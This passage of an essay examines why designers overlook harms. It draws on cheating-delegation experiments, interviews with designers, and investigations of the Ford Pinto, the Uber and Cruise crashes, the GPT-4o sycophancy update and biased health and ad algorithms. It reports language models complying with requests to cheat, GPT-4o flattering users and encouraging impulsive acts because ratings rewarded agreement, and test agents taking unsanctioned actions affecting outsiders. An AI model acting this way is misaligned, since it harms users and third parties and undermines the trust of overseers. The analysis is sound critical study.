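| A program with a goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

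Köbis and colleagues expected honesty to fall in the last two groups, and explain this by most people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. To cheat by writing rules, a participant has to state explicitly that the program should report a 6 when the die shows a 2, whereas a participant with a dial can ask for profit and leave the program to work out the lies. The researchers were therefore surprised that honesty also dropped in the group that wrote rules, from 95% to 75%.

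The 15% figure probably makes people look less honest than they were. Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest only if they set the dial all the way to the accuracy end, so someone choosing among the seven positions at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. People with money at stake probably didn't choose at random, but some may have seen a middle position as a sensible balance between two respectable aims. The main results held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported rolls instead of these categories, and changing the labels on the dial made little difference. Neither check shows whether people who chose middle positions thought they were asking for lies.

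Simple ignorance is an unlikely explanation for why some participants chose dishonest examples to train the program. Köbis and colleagues asked a separate sample what a program trained on each set of examples would do, and the most common answers were correct, so these participants probably knew roughly what they would get. But participants don't seem to have sought deniability either. The researchers had predicted that more people would delegate when they could use examples or a dial, but about half delegated whichever method was available.

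Designers are in a similar position in one respect. An engineer who rewards the vacuum cleaner for the area it covers never has to write the rule "restart at full power even if there is a cat on the lid". Writing that rule would make the engineer think of the cat. However, the participants in the experiment were choosing whether to cheat, while the engineer may not have thought of the harm.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a language model. The writers said that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for people and those for machines. Independent raters put the figure at 40%. Some writers may not have seen the dishonesty in their own words, or may have seen it and not admitted it. The raters may also have been too suspicious, since GPT-4, an OpenAI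 language model, classified 26% of the instructions as asking for cheating.

A larger difference appeared when agents carried out the instructions. When people asked for full cheating in the die-roll task, three of the four language models, all now old, complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%. Many of the human agents refused, even though they lost money by refusing. The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax task in which people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. When asked to cheat fully, human and machine agents each declared the whole income 35% of the time. But 39% of the human agents declared part of it, compared with 4% of the machines, which mostly declared nothing.

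This matters for hidden consequences because a person who receives a bad instruction can object to it, or at least soften it. An employee told to maximise profit may point out that the plan involves lying to customers, which the manager may not have considered until then. If a program carries out the same instruction without comment, the manager loses that chance to notice the problem.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the instructions. A general reminder about fairness and a specific one that misreporting a roll is dishonest were less effective than an outright ban on misreporting. For the three more recent models in the die-roll task, only the ban, placed at the end of the user's message, made refusal the most common response. Like Scheutz's list of impermissible actions, such a ban covers only the actions that someone thought to forbid.

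### From the laboratory to the design office

Köbis and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and aimed for a mix of age, gender and ethnicity similar to that of the US population. They didn't expect participants to know how to program, so they explained each method with text and a looping video. Engineers have a much better idea of what a program will do with a goal, which might make it harder for them to pretend they didn't know. That knowledge might also make setting goals so routine that they never think of it as a moral act, and the experiments don't show which is more likely.

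The stakes also differed from those in engineering work. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating in the die-roll task, and cheating in the tax task hurt a charity they said they strongly supported. An engineer who overlooks a harm rarely profits from it personally, and the person harmed is usually a stranger who is affected months later. The same researchers repeated their result with a similar sample, but that does not establish how people behave at work.

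Some experiments have compared students with professionals, and the results are mixed. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel describe one in which students estimated the value of a fictitious company. All of them read the same information, but some played the buyer, some the seller, and some an auditor advising one or the other. The sellers' auditors gave estimates 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did. The researchers found similar results when they repeated the study with professional auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, so training in objectivity apparently did little to prevent this bias.

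In a 1990 experiment by Wit and Wilke, students and managers responded differently to rewards, which a study of undergraduates alone would have missed. Participants played managers of a chemical company who had to choose between storing waste, which was cheaper in the short term, and treating it, which was better for the community in the long term. For the 124 undergraduates, rewards and punishments worked equally well whether they came from the parent company or the government. For the 239 real managers, rewards from the parent company worked very well, but rewards from the government backfired.

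Dennis Gioia handled recalls at Ford and did not see the Pinto's fires as a moral problem. His account suggests that people in engineering companies can also overlook moral issues. But even with better samples, these experiments would be poor evidence about harms that no one on a team has imagined, because the researchers built a familiar moral issue, such as lying or breaking an agreement, into each task. They measured how people lose sight of a norm they already accept, so their results are good evidence about the programmer who regards the ranking of websites as a question of relevance.

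### What designers tell interviewers

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers from ten North American universities who worked on applied subjects such as robotics, computer vision and security. Half were doctoral students or postdocs and half were professors, and all had some industry experience. All said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

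Eighteen of the 20 researchers recalled at least one such consequence from their own work, so they can hardly have thought that these happen only to other people. One had put a demonstration online, expecting few people to try it, and users sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. Another changed research topic after reading comments on Reddit about a problem she had not considered. Most learned about such effects after they had built something, or from a chance remark at a lab meeting.

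Do and colleagues found two main barriers. The first was a lack of formal methods and guidelines. Researchers did not know how to start, when they had done enough, or whom to ask, and junior researchers often relied on their supervisors to spot problems. The second was an academic system that rewards fast publication. One participant described the urge to get results instead of stopping to think about consequences. Another said colleagues in machine learning could go from a new project to a finished paper in three months.

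Several researchers also relied on their university's ethics board, which reviews studies that involve human participants, to catch moral issues. But US federal rules specifically prevent these boards from considering a project's wider effects on society, so a researcher who passes the review may feel reassured about effects the board wasn't allowed to consider. Others relied on their good intentions. One said that because her research was meant to reduce a problem, it made little sense to worry about its negative consequences.

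Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, found a similar gap in industry. They interviewed six people at five companies, ranging from a healthcare software firm with fewer than 25 employees to a vehicle manufacturer with more than 25,000. All six agreed that taking ethics into account would be useful for their organisation, but said that their development practices did not do so. One tried to avoid the word "ethics" because everyone understands it differently and can decide that it has nothing to do with their work.

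The respondents worried about systems that behaved unpredictably, and some had removed features or restricted where a system could operate. But they thought of harm mainly as physical injury, and some believed that a purely digital product, such as a business intelligence system, could do no direct harm. Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that developers ignored social, emotional and systemic effects. Systemic effects arise when many systems and people interact. For example, they suggest that human drivers may become more cautious around self-driving cars and behave in ways that confuse the cars.

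Six interviews are too few to show how common this view is. The questions may also have shaped the answers, because Vakkuri and colleagues organised the interviews around transparency, predictability, accountability and responsibility, and left out fairness. A developer asked about documentation and faulty outputs may not mention the customers' loneliness, even if they have thought about it. The finding about physical harm is more convincing because it comes from what people said when they discussed harm.

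The developers also left the final responsibility with users. They felt that a doctor or factory worker should judge the system's suggestions critically, but would gain little from learning how the system worked. One developer was unsure how to explain to users that the information might be wrong, and had not really spoken to any of them.

The healthcare company respondent's answer recalls the experiments with fines. This developer said the rules on medical software were so strict and clear that the team thought about ethics even less. Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that regulation makes developers deal with ethical issues and raises their awareness of them. The first claim seems right, but the developer's remark casts doubt on the second. It suggests that a team can follow every rule while leaving the ethical thinking to whoever wrote the rules, which works as long as the rules cover the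 harm.

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford offered a reason for such narrow views in their 2020 paper *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, which makes an argument about the research literature and includes no interviews. They criticize researchers for relying on a few examples, mostly of systems that distribute opportunities unfairly or depict groups of people badly, and using them to justify technical fixes. Someone who learns about harm from these examples will look for similar harms. People and animals that never use the system, such as cyclists and cats, are the most likely to be overlooked.

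Even an imaginative team can overlook a harm when work is divided. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for their 2023 paper on what they call "dislocated accountabilities". Engineers now build many systems from modules made by others, then pass the results on to other people. The interviewees often did not think that the questions in ethical guidelines were theirs to answer, or that they had the power or ability to answer them. They tended to assign such work to the previous or next person in the chain.

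Suppose one company makes a robot vacuum cleaner's motor controller, another writes the navigation software, and a third assembles the product. The first company doesn't know that its controller will go into something a cat can sit on. The second knows that the machine will operate in homes but can't change how sharply the motor starts. The third could ask for a gentler start but assumes the suppliers have tested their own parts. A survey of all three companies might find no one who lacked moral awareness in general or gained anything from hurting cats.

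### Blindness or incentives

The remedy depends on why designers overlook a harm. If they cannot see it, they need examples, better methods and colleagues with other experiences. If they could see it but have reasons not to look, the company has to change what it rewards. Much of the evidence fits either explanation, and sometimes the same person provides evidence for both.

Rees and colleagues describe an exercise in which people choose between four investment funds. Most pick one with excellent returns and hardly any bad periods, whose record follows that of a fund that put its clients' money with Bernard Madoff, whose investment business was a fraud. Returns that good and that steady are practically impossible, but this fades from most people's minds while they compare the funds. Rees and colleagues also quote a trader who knew about Madoff's fund at the time. He and his coworkers knew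 that the returns were statistically impossible and wondered how Madoff did it, but "that's where it stopped." Rees and colleagues present this as a case of fading, but it sounds more like the trader saw the problem and decided not to pursue it.

One researcher in Do and colleagues' study is just as hard to classify. The researcher had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. Do and colleagues report that the researcher neither anticipated nor reacted to this effect. But the researcher explained accepting it by saying "that is kind of why they were funding us", which makes it hard to call the effect unforeseen.

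In a 1998 experiment by Tenbrunsel, negotiators with a chance of winning $100 misrepresented their information more often than those who could win $1. The obvious interpretation is that they weighed the pros and cons and decided to lie. Rees and colleagues suggest another, that a large prize makes people concentrate on themselves until they stop noticing the other party's interests. They cite a finding that incentives make people's moral image of themselves less accessible. Both interpretations predict more lying for $100, so the experiment doesn't show which is right.

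The evidence on time pressure is more revealing. Kern and Chugh (2009), whose work Rees and colleagues also discuss, found that negotiators who faced a possible loss were more likely to lie and gather insider information than those who faced a possible gain, but only when they were in a hurry. People who had calculated that lying would help them should have reached the same conclusion with more time, so the lapse looks automatic. For a design team, however, time pressure usually comes from deadlines that result from the company's incentives.

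That suggests the two explanations may be parts of a single process. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel use the term "motivated blindness" for the tendency to overlook information that goes against one's interests. They interpret the auditors, for example, as taking in the same facts in a biased way, without consciously deciding to favour their clients. If this interpretation is right, the auditors were sincere and their incentives still caused the error. Such people would honestly say no if asked whether they had noticed a problem, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that they needed more training. Tenbrunsel and Messick argued in 2004 that ethics training achieves little because it does not deal with self-deception.

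The interviews alone can't establish which process is at work. Do and colleagues link one barrier, the lack of methods, to Merton's obstacle of ignorance, and the other, the pressure to publish, to his "imperious immediacy of interest". But both barriers come from what people said about themselves, and it is more comfortable to say "I had no guidelines" than "I wanted the paper". None of the 20 reported using the existing toolkits for thinking about consequences. They may never have heard of them, but a researcher who badly wanted a method would probably have searched for one, so this seems to favour incentives slightly.

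The same researchers did consider consequences when a grant application or conference required it. This also doesn't show whether they had previously not thought of the question or had lacked a reason to consider it, because a compulsory statement both reminds people of the question and penalizes them for ignoring it. Vakkuri and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be unaware of wider harms or may ignore them to finish their tasks.

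A better experiment could give real design teams the same brief for a product with a harm that is hard to notice, and assign the teams at random to four groups. One group would get a list of the people and animals the product might affect. Another would get a bonus for every plausible harm it reported. The third would get both and the fourth neither. If the teams simply can't see the harm, the list should help without the bonus, and the bonus should do little by itself. If they lack only a reason to look, the bonus should be enough. If incentives cause them to miss the harm, the list should work much better in the group that also gets the bonus. The researchers would have to choose the size of the bonus carefully, since a small one might lead teams to treat a moral question as a poorly paid task.

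## Investigations of individual failures

Investigations of real failures examine harms that happened, whereas experiments on overlooked harms have to invent them. Investigators can use crash recordings, internal messages and interviews to work out what people knew when they made the choice that led to the harm. The oldest case in this section concerns an ordinary car with a human driver. It includes a detailed account by a man who read the accident reports, voted to leave the car on the road and saw no ethical issue in doing so.

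### The Ford Pinto

Ford introduced the Pinto in 1970 to compete with small European and Japanese cars. The engineers had to keep its weight under 2,000 pounds and its cost under $2,000. They brought it to production in about 25 months, when the industry average was 43. They put the fuel tank between the rear axle and the bumper, which was standard practice. Moving it would have taken up luggage space. In a rear-end collision, studs on the axle housing could puncture the tank, the filler neck could tear away, and sparks could ignite the petrol.

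Ford's crash tests revealed the fault, but by then the company was already making the tools for production. The tanks ruptured in eight of the 11 cars tested, and the other three had some modification to protect the tank. One possible fix would have cost $11 a car.

*Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 2013; first published in 1992) reproduces an internal Ford calculation about a fuel tank fix. At $11 per vehicle, fixing 12.5 million vehicles would cost about $137 million. The benefit was put at $49.5 million, from preventing 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 burn injuries at $67,000 each and the loss of 2,100 vehicles at $700 each. On these figures, the fix was worth making only if a life was worth about $690,000 or more. This famous calculation is weak evidence of why Ford left the Pinto's tank unchanged, because it covers all cars and trucks with similar tanks, and Gioia, who joined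 Ford two years after the Pinto went on sale, took it from a 1977 exposé.

As a student he had protested against the Vietnam War and criticised business in his MBA classes, and he joined Ford hoping to change it from inside. In 1973 he became its recall coordinator, with about 100 recalls under way and many more files on possible ones. He treated a file as a problem if failures were frequent or had a directly traceable cause, and the Pinto met neither test. Over time he received a few reports of cars that had burned after slow collisions. One included photographs of a Pinto in which several people had died. It disturbed him, but he filed it with the others.

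Gioia later saw a burned Pinto at a Ford depot, and it revolted him so much that he asked his department to consider a recall. Everyone at the meeting, including him, voted against recommending one. The group then learned of the old crash tests and reopened the case. It compared the Pinto with rival small cars, found that the Pinto was the worst but not by a wide margin, and again voted against recommending a recall. Ford recalled the cars only in 1978, after the federal road safety agency had declared them defective. That August three teenage girls died when a van hit their Pinto from behind.

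Gioia explains his votes by what psychologists call a script, a mental pattern people use to interpret a familiar kind of situation and decide how to respond. Following his script for recalls, he compared each new file with typical cases, such as brakes that failed or wheels that fell off. If a file did not match, he put it aside. He could hardly have managed the workload otherwise. The script contained no ethical questions, and after suppressing his distress for some months, he had learned to ignore it. The company's vocabulary probably made this easier. Its lawyers had banned the word "problem" in favour of "condition", the sort of euphemism that Tenbrunsel and Messick connect with ethical fading.

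He owned a Pinto himself and sold it to his sister, which makes it hard to believe that he was knowingly hiding a danger.

The script explains the neglected photographs better than the second vote. By then the group had crash data and a reason to discuss the case, and it decided that a car only slightly worse than its rivals did not need a recall. Gioia replies that even deliberate thought depends on existing mental patterns, which may be true but would excuse almost any decision. The members had adopted the standard "no worse than the competition" and could have asked whether the competition was good enough.

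### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with experimental driving software, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings.

The software predicted each object's path partly from a typical goal, so it normally predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along it. One of the design choices was to assign no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict that they would cross, but only from their movement and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions.

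In Tempe this combination was fatal. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then several times as one or the other, and then as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new, stationary object. It didn't place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

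The other choice was to have the software wait when avoiding a collision required very hard or very sudden braking. It waited for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The worry was reasonable, since needless braking makes rear-end crashes more likely. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though NTSB does not attribute those crashes to needless braking.

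After the one-second delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision altogether. In Tempe, hard braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, as hard as its other settings allowed, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because one of those settings limited how quickly the braking could build up. With the looser limit Uber adopted afterwards, it would have hit her at about 20 to 25 mph, a speed pedestrians are much more likely to survive. The earlier failure to predict her path therefore did more harm than the delay, although the delay is easier to describe and condemn.

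People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks, but the goals in the company's software did not reflect this. The company trained its operators with motorised dummies that crossed this way, and operators told the NTSB that they met such pedestrians on test drives.

Two safeguards might have prevented the collision. The first was the Volvo's own emergency braking. In 20 simulations that Volvo ran, it avoided the woman in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph before hitting her in the other three. Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank commands from both systems. The second safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing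 one. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and about five months earlier Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely checked the recordings.

After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it could predict a pedestrian crossing anywhere and would keep each object's earlier positions. Uber also removed the delay, and it reported no increase in false alarms after these changes. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show that the original worry about false alarms was mistaken at 45 mph.

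### The Cruise robotaxi

A driverless taxi in San Francisco did too much in an emergency on 2 October 2023, unlike the Tempe car, which had done too little. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of the taxi, which braked, hit her and ran over her. It stopped with her underneath, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

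The pull-over was a safety feature, meant to move the car out of traffic after some kinds of collision and bring it to what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this term sounds stronger than it is, since it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise also had a practical reason to keep its cars out of the way, because San Francisco officials had complained that the cars blocked roads and emergency crews.

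Koopman assembled a timeline from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The paths that the software predicts for the other car and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The other car hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane; braking now would avoid her |
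| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The mistake about the side impact was decisive because it meant the software did not consider that somebody might be under the car. The robotaxi's own body had blocked much of the laser sensors' view of the pedestrian. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists another error from the Exponent report, about the car's own location, and reports that the car would have made an emergency stop without these errors. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so this harm, like the cat's sprained ankle, happened while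 every part did what its makers had specified.

Cruise also had remote staff in Arizona who could see and hear what happened around a car, and they connected within five seconds. But the car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, without needing anyone's permission. One staff member later recalled hearing the bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the software should not have moved the car without the staff's approval just after losing track of a pedestrian who was probably injured. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

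Cruise staff called the expectation that the car could have tracked the pedestrian "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence of events was hard to foresee, and the company had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. But a person under the wheels is one of the more obvious possibilities after a car hits something, and a designer of the pull-over could have considered it without imagining a hit-and-run driver in the next lane.

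Cruise's handling of the crash also kept the dragging hidden from outsiders. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, describes a company fixated on correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. An engineer posted a message about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees learned of it before the company met officials that day. In briefings with regulators, staff played a video, or tried to over poor connections, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

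### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version became sycophantic. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced this partly to a new training signal.

OpenAI trains its models by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals. OpenAI wanted to make better use of feedback, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so the ratings, a proxy objective for helpfulness, sometimes reward agreement instead. OpenAI believes that this and other changes,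 each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Someone asks about a bad business plan. The main signal scores an honest reply at 8 and a flattering one at 6, while a new signal scores them at 5 and 9. If the new signal has a weight of 0.3, the honest reply wins by 9.5 to 8.7. The honest reply would also win if the team tested a second new signal, with the same scores and weight, on its own. With both new signals added, the flattering reply wins by 11.4 to 11.

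Most of OpenAI's checks favoured release. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on set questions before it is in use, generally looked good. None of those that informed the release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users, so they would not have caught a model that was too agreeable to ordinary ones. In the A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results, people seemed to like it. But one of the measures in such tests was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down rating that the update had added to the training, so a good score on it could not show whether the rating itself was flawed.

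Only some of the expert testers had noticed anything, and they reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable numbers and released the update. It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began to restore the previous version on Monday. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

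In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) argues that the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. That seems fair, but the rule it implies is hard to apply. Testers who spend days with a new model will often find something odd, and OpenAI does not report how many earlier updates also felt slightly off but turned out to be harmless. OpenAI also calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and it reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without the ratings. In its earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says only that the update relied too much on short-term feedback.

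### A test that affected outsiders

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported on agents that had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real third parties during a test with internet access. The design of the test was as relevant as the design of the agents. Internet access lets testers see how an agent handles live websites and other people's systems, which a simulation can only partly reproduce, but it also means that a mistake can affect people who don't know a test is taking place.

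The woman in Tempe was in a similar position, since Uber was testing its car on a public road to find errors in its software. A test is usually the check before a release, but a test that can affect outsiders needs its own hazard analysis and a barrier that can block an action before it takes effect, because someone reading the records afterwards can only report the harm.

### How these harms stayed hidden

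Of the four ways a harm can be hidden, the Cruise case comes closest to an effect nobody foresaw. Cruise's engineers had planned for collisions and for cars that block traffic, but apparently not for a collision that left a person under the car. Even so, "nobody foresaw it" is truer of this exact event than of the general kind of event.

Gioia's first vote is the clearest example of someone knowing about an effect without seeing it as a moral matter. He knew that people might be dying, yet years later he remembered "no strong *ethical* overtones to the case whatsoever". OpenAI's testers may have been in a similar but milder position. They described the change as one of tone and style, which sounds like a matter of taste, but the tone included encouragement to act on anger.

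Uber's design made the human operator responsible for whatever the software could not handle, so its engineers could leave jaywalkers to the operator. The operator, in turn, had taken the same route 73 times and had apparently come to trust the car. Cruise's remote staff were meant to be a similar backstop, but the software acted without waiting for them.

In two cases, the harm accumulated across many incidents. Ford received its reports a few at a time, and no single fire met the standard for a recall. A single flattering reply from ChatGPT does little harm, but about 500 million people used it each week. OpenAI's design changes also accumulated, as they were each sensible individually but produced a bad update when combined.

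In three of the cases, the missing knowledge already existed inside the company. Ford had its crash tests, Uber had its training course and OpenAI had its uneasy testers. Gioia's department did not know about the crash tests when it first voted, and nobody had turned Uber's training scenario into a software requirement. More imagination would not have helped much in these cases. Somebody had to bring the facts to the people making the decisions, and those people had to take them into account.

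### Limits of case evidence

The way investigations work may partly explain that pattern. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. An investigator who looks for warnings in a company's records will usually find some, because large companies produce warnings about many things that never happen. Gioia, for example, saw the photographs of the burned Pinto, which stand out to a reader today, among hundreds of reports that looked much the same, and he sometimes confused the details of one case with another.

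For several years after he began teaching the case, he thought he had been right not to recommend a recall. Later he decided he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road. The facts had not changed, and he admits that his reflections might be "personal revisionist history".

Investigators can reduce the bias by judging a decision by what its makers could have checked at the time. Uber could have simulated a pedestrian crossing a road away from a crosswalk, a scenario it had already thought of. OpenAI could have measured sycophancy, a risk it had discussed. It is harder to name a routine test that would have led Cruise's engineers to anticipate a woman being thrown under their car by another car, though a test with a dummy under a stationary car would have been simple.

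These accounts also came from parties with interests of their own. OpenAI is the only source for most of what happened inside OpenAI. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. The firm did not interview the regulators who accused Cruise of misleading them. It relied mainly on company documents and employees' memories to conclude that Cruise had not set out to mislead anyone, and it could not establish which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles. The safety of the cars was outside the scope of its review. Koopman is independent and much more critical, but he worked from the same reports, parts of which Cruise had blacked out.

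The NTSB has no stake in the product, and its account of the Tempe crash is the most reliable of the set. But some of the evidence about what would have prevented the crash came from simulations by Volvo and Uber, and each company had reasons to want its own system to look good. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard Volvo. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it, which supports Volvo's result better than another simulation would have.

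The most serious limit is that people investigate only the failures they notice. The NTSB examined the one crash in which Uber's delay contributed to a death. It did not count the times when the same delay stopped a car from braking hard for a plastic bag with a lorry close behind, so its report cannot show whether the delay did more harm than good overall. Investigating only noticed failures also means that bad designs can be missed as well as good ones. Gioia's group found that the fuel tanks of other small cars ruptured at speeds not much higher than the Pinto's did. People presumably burned in some of those cars too, but the Pinto was the worst and became the famous case.

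## Statistical studies of systems in use

Some harms never produce a failure that anyone could investigate. A patient who misses out on extra nursing care doesn't know that a healthier patient got the place, and people don't complain about job advertisements they never saw. Such harms show up only in comparisons of thousands of people or prices. Economists and computer scientists have made these comparisons for software that ranks patients, delivers advertisements and sets prices.

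### A health-care program that predicted cost

Many American hospitals and insurers give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so they use software to find the patients who will need it most. By industry estimates, they use such software on roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used program with a large academic hospital's records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The program gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

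The design choice was the target, the quantity that the program learned to predict. The program used a year of insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost was a proxy for need. This choice was standard in the industry and seemed reasonable at first sight, since sicker people generally get more care.

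Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and White patients with similar scores had similar actual costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, however, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients. All the patients had insurance, but poverty can still make it harder to get to appointments. The researchers also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently.

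To see how these two findings combine, take an invented example in which each chronic illness leads to $9,000 of care a year for a White patient and $7,200 for a Black patient. A predicted cost of $36,000 then means four illnesses in a White patient and five in a Black patient. Both get the same score, and the prediction is correct for both. The real gap was similar. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the program already did that well and cost was the wrong thing to predict.

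The researchers then trained three new programs on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each program scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of the group who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
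| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing cost with illness as the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The new group also accounted for less of the total cost, so a hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients has some reason to prefer the original target. But these care programmes work mostly by preventing medical crises, and avoidable cost fits that purpose better than total cost. The illness target still probably misses undiagnosed conditions, which may be more common among people who have trouble getting care.

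In a simulation from the same paper, removing the disparity raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above that line with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The increase measures the size of the disparity and is not a prediction of what a new target would achieve.

Doctors had the final say over many patients but did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's own test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

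Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

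### Advertisements that go where views are cheap

The health-care program would have treated Black patients unfairly even if no other hospital had used it. In online advertising, the outcome also depends on other advertisers' decisions. Each time someone opens a page, the platform automatically runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person, and it often bids on an advertiser's behalf to get as many views as possible for the money.

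*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) reports a field test of an advertisement for careers in science and technology. The advertisement was explicitly meant to reach men and women equally, but fewer women than men saw it. The Lazaridis Institute's summary explains that many advertisers want to reach young women, especially those between 25 and 34, so showing them any advertisement costs more. Companies selling cosmetics or clothes bid up that price for reasons unrelated to engineering careers, and software that looks for the cheapest views then shows the careers advertisement to more men.

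Suppose an employer advertising a job can buy 1,000 views by men and 1,000 by women. Of the men's views, 500 cost two cents each and 500 cost four. Of the women's, 250 cost two cents and 750 cost four. With $15, the employer can buy the 750 cheapest views, and only a third are by women. With $65, it can buy all 2,000, and half are by women. The budget, which an employer might set without considering gender, therefore determines what share of the people who see the ad are women.

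A larger experiment found this pattern on Facebook. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements, which people saw millions of times. When they ran identical advertisements with the same target audience, viewers were over 55% male for those with very low budgets and under 45% male for those with high budgets.

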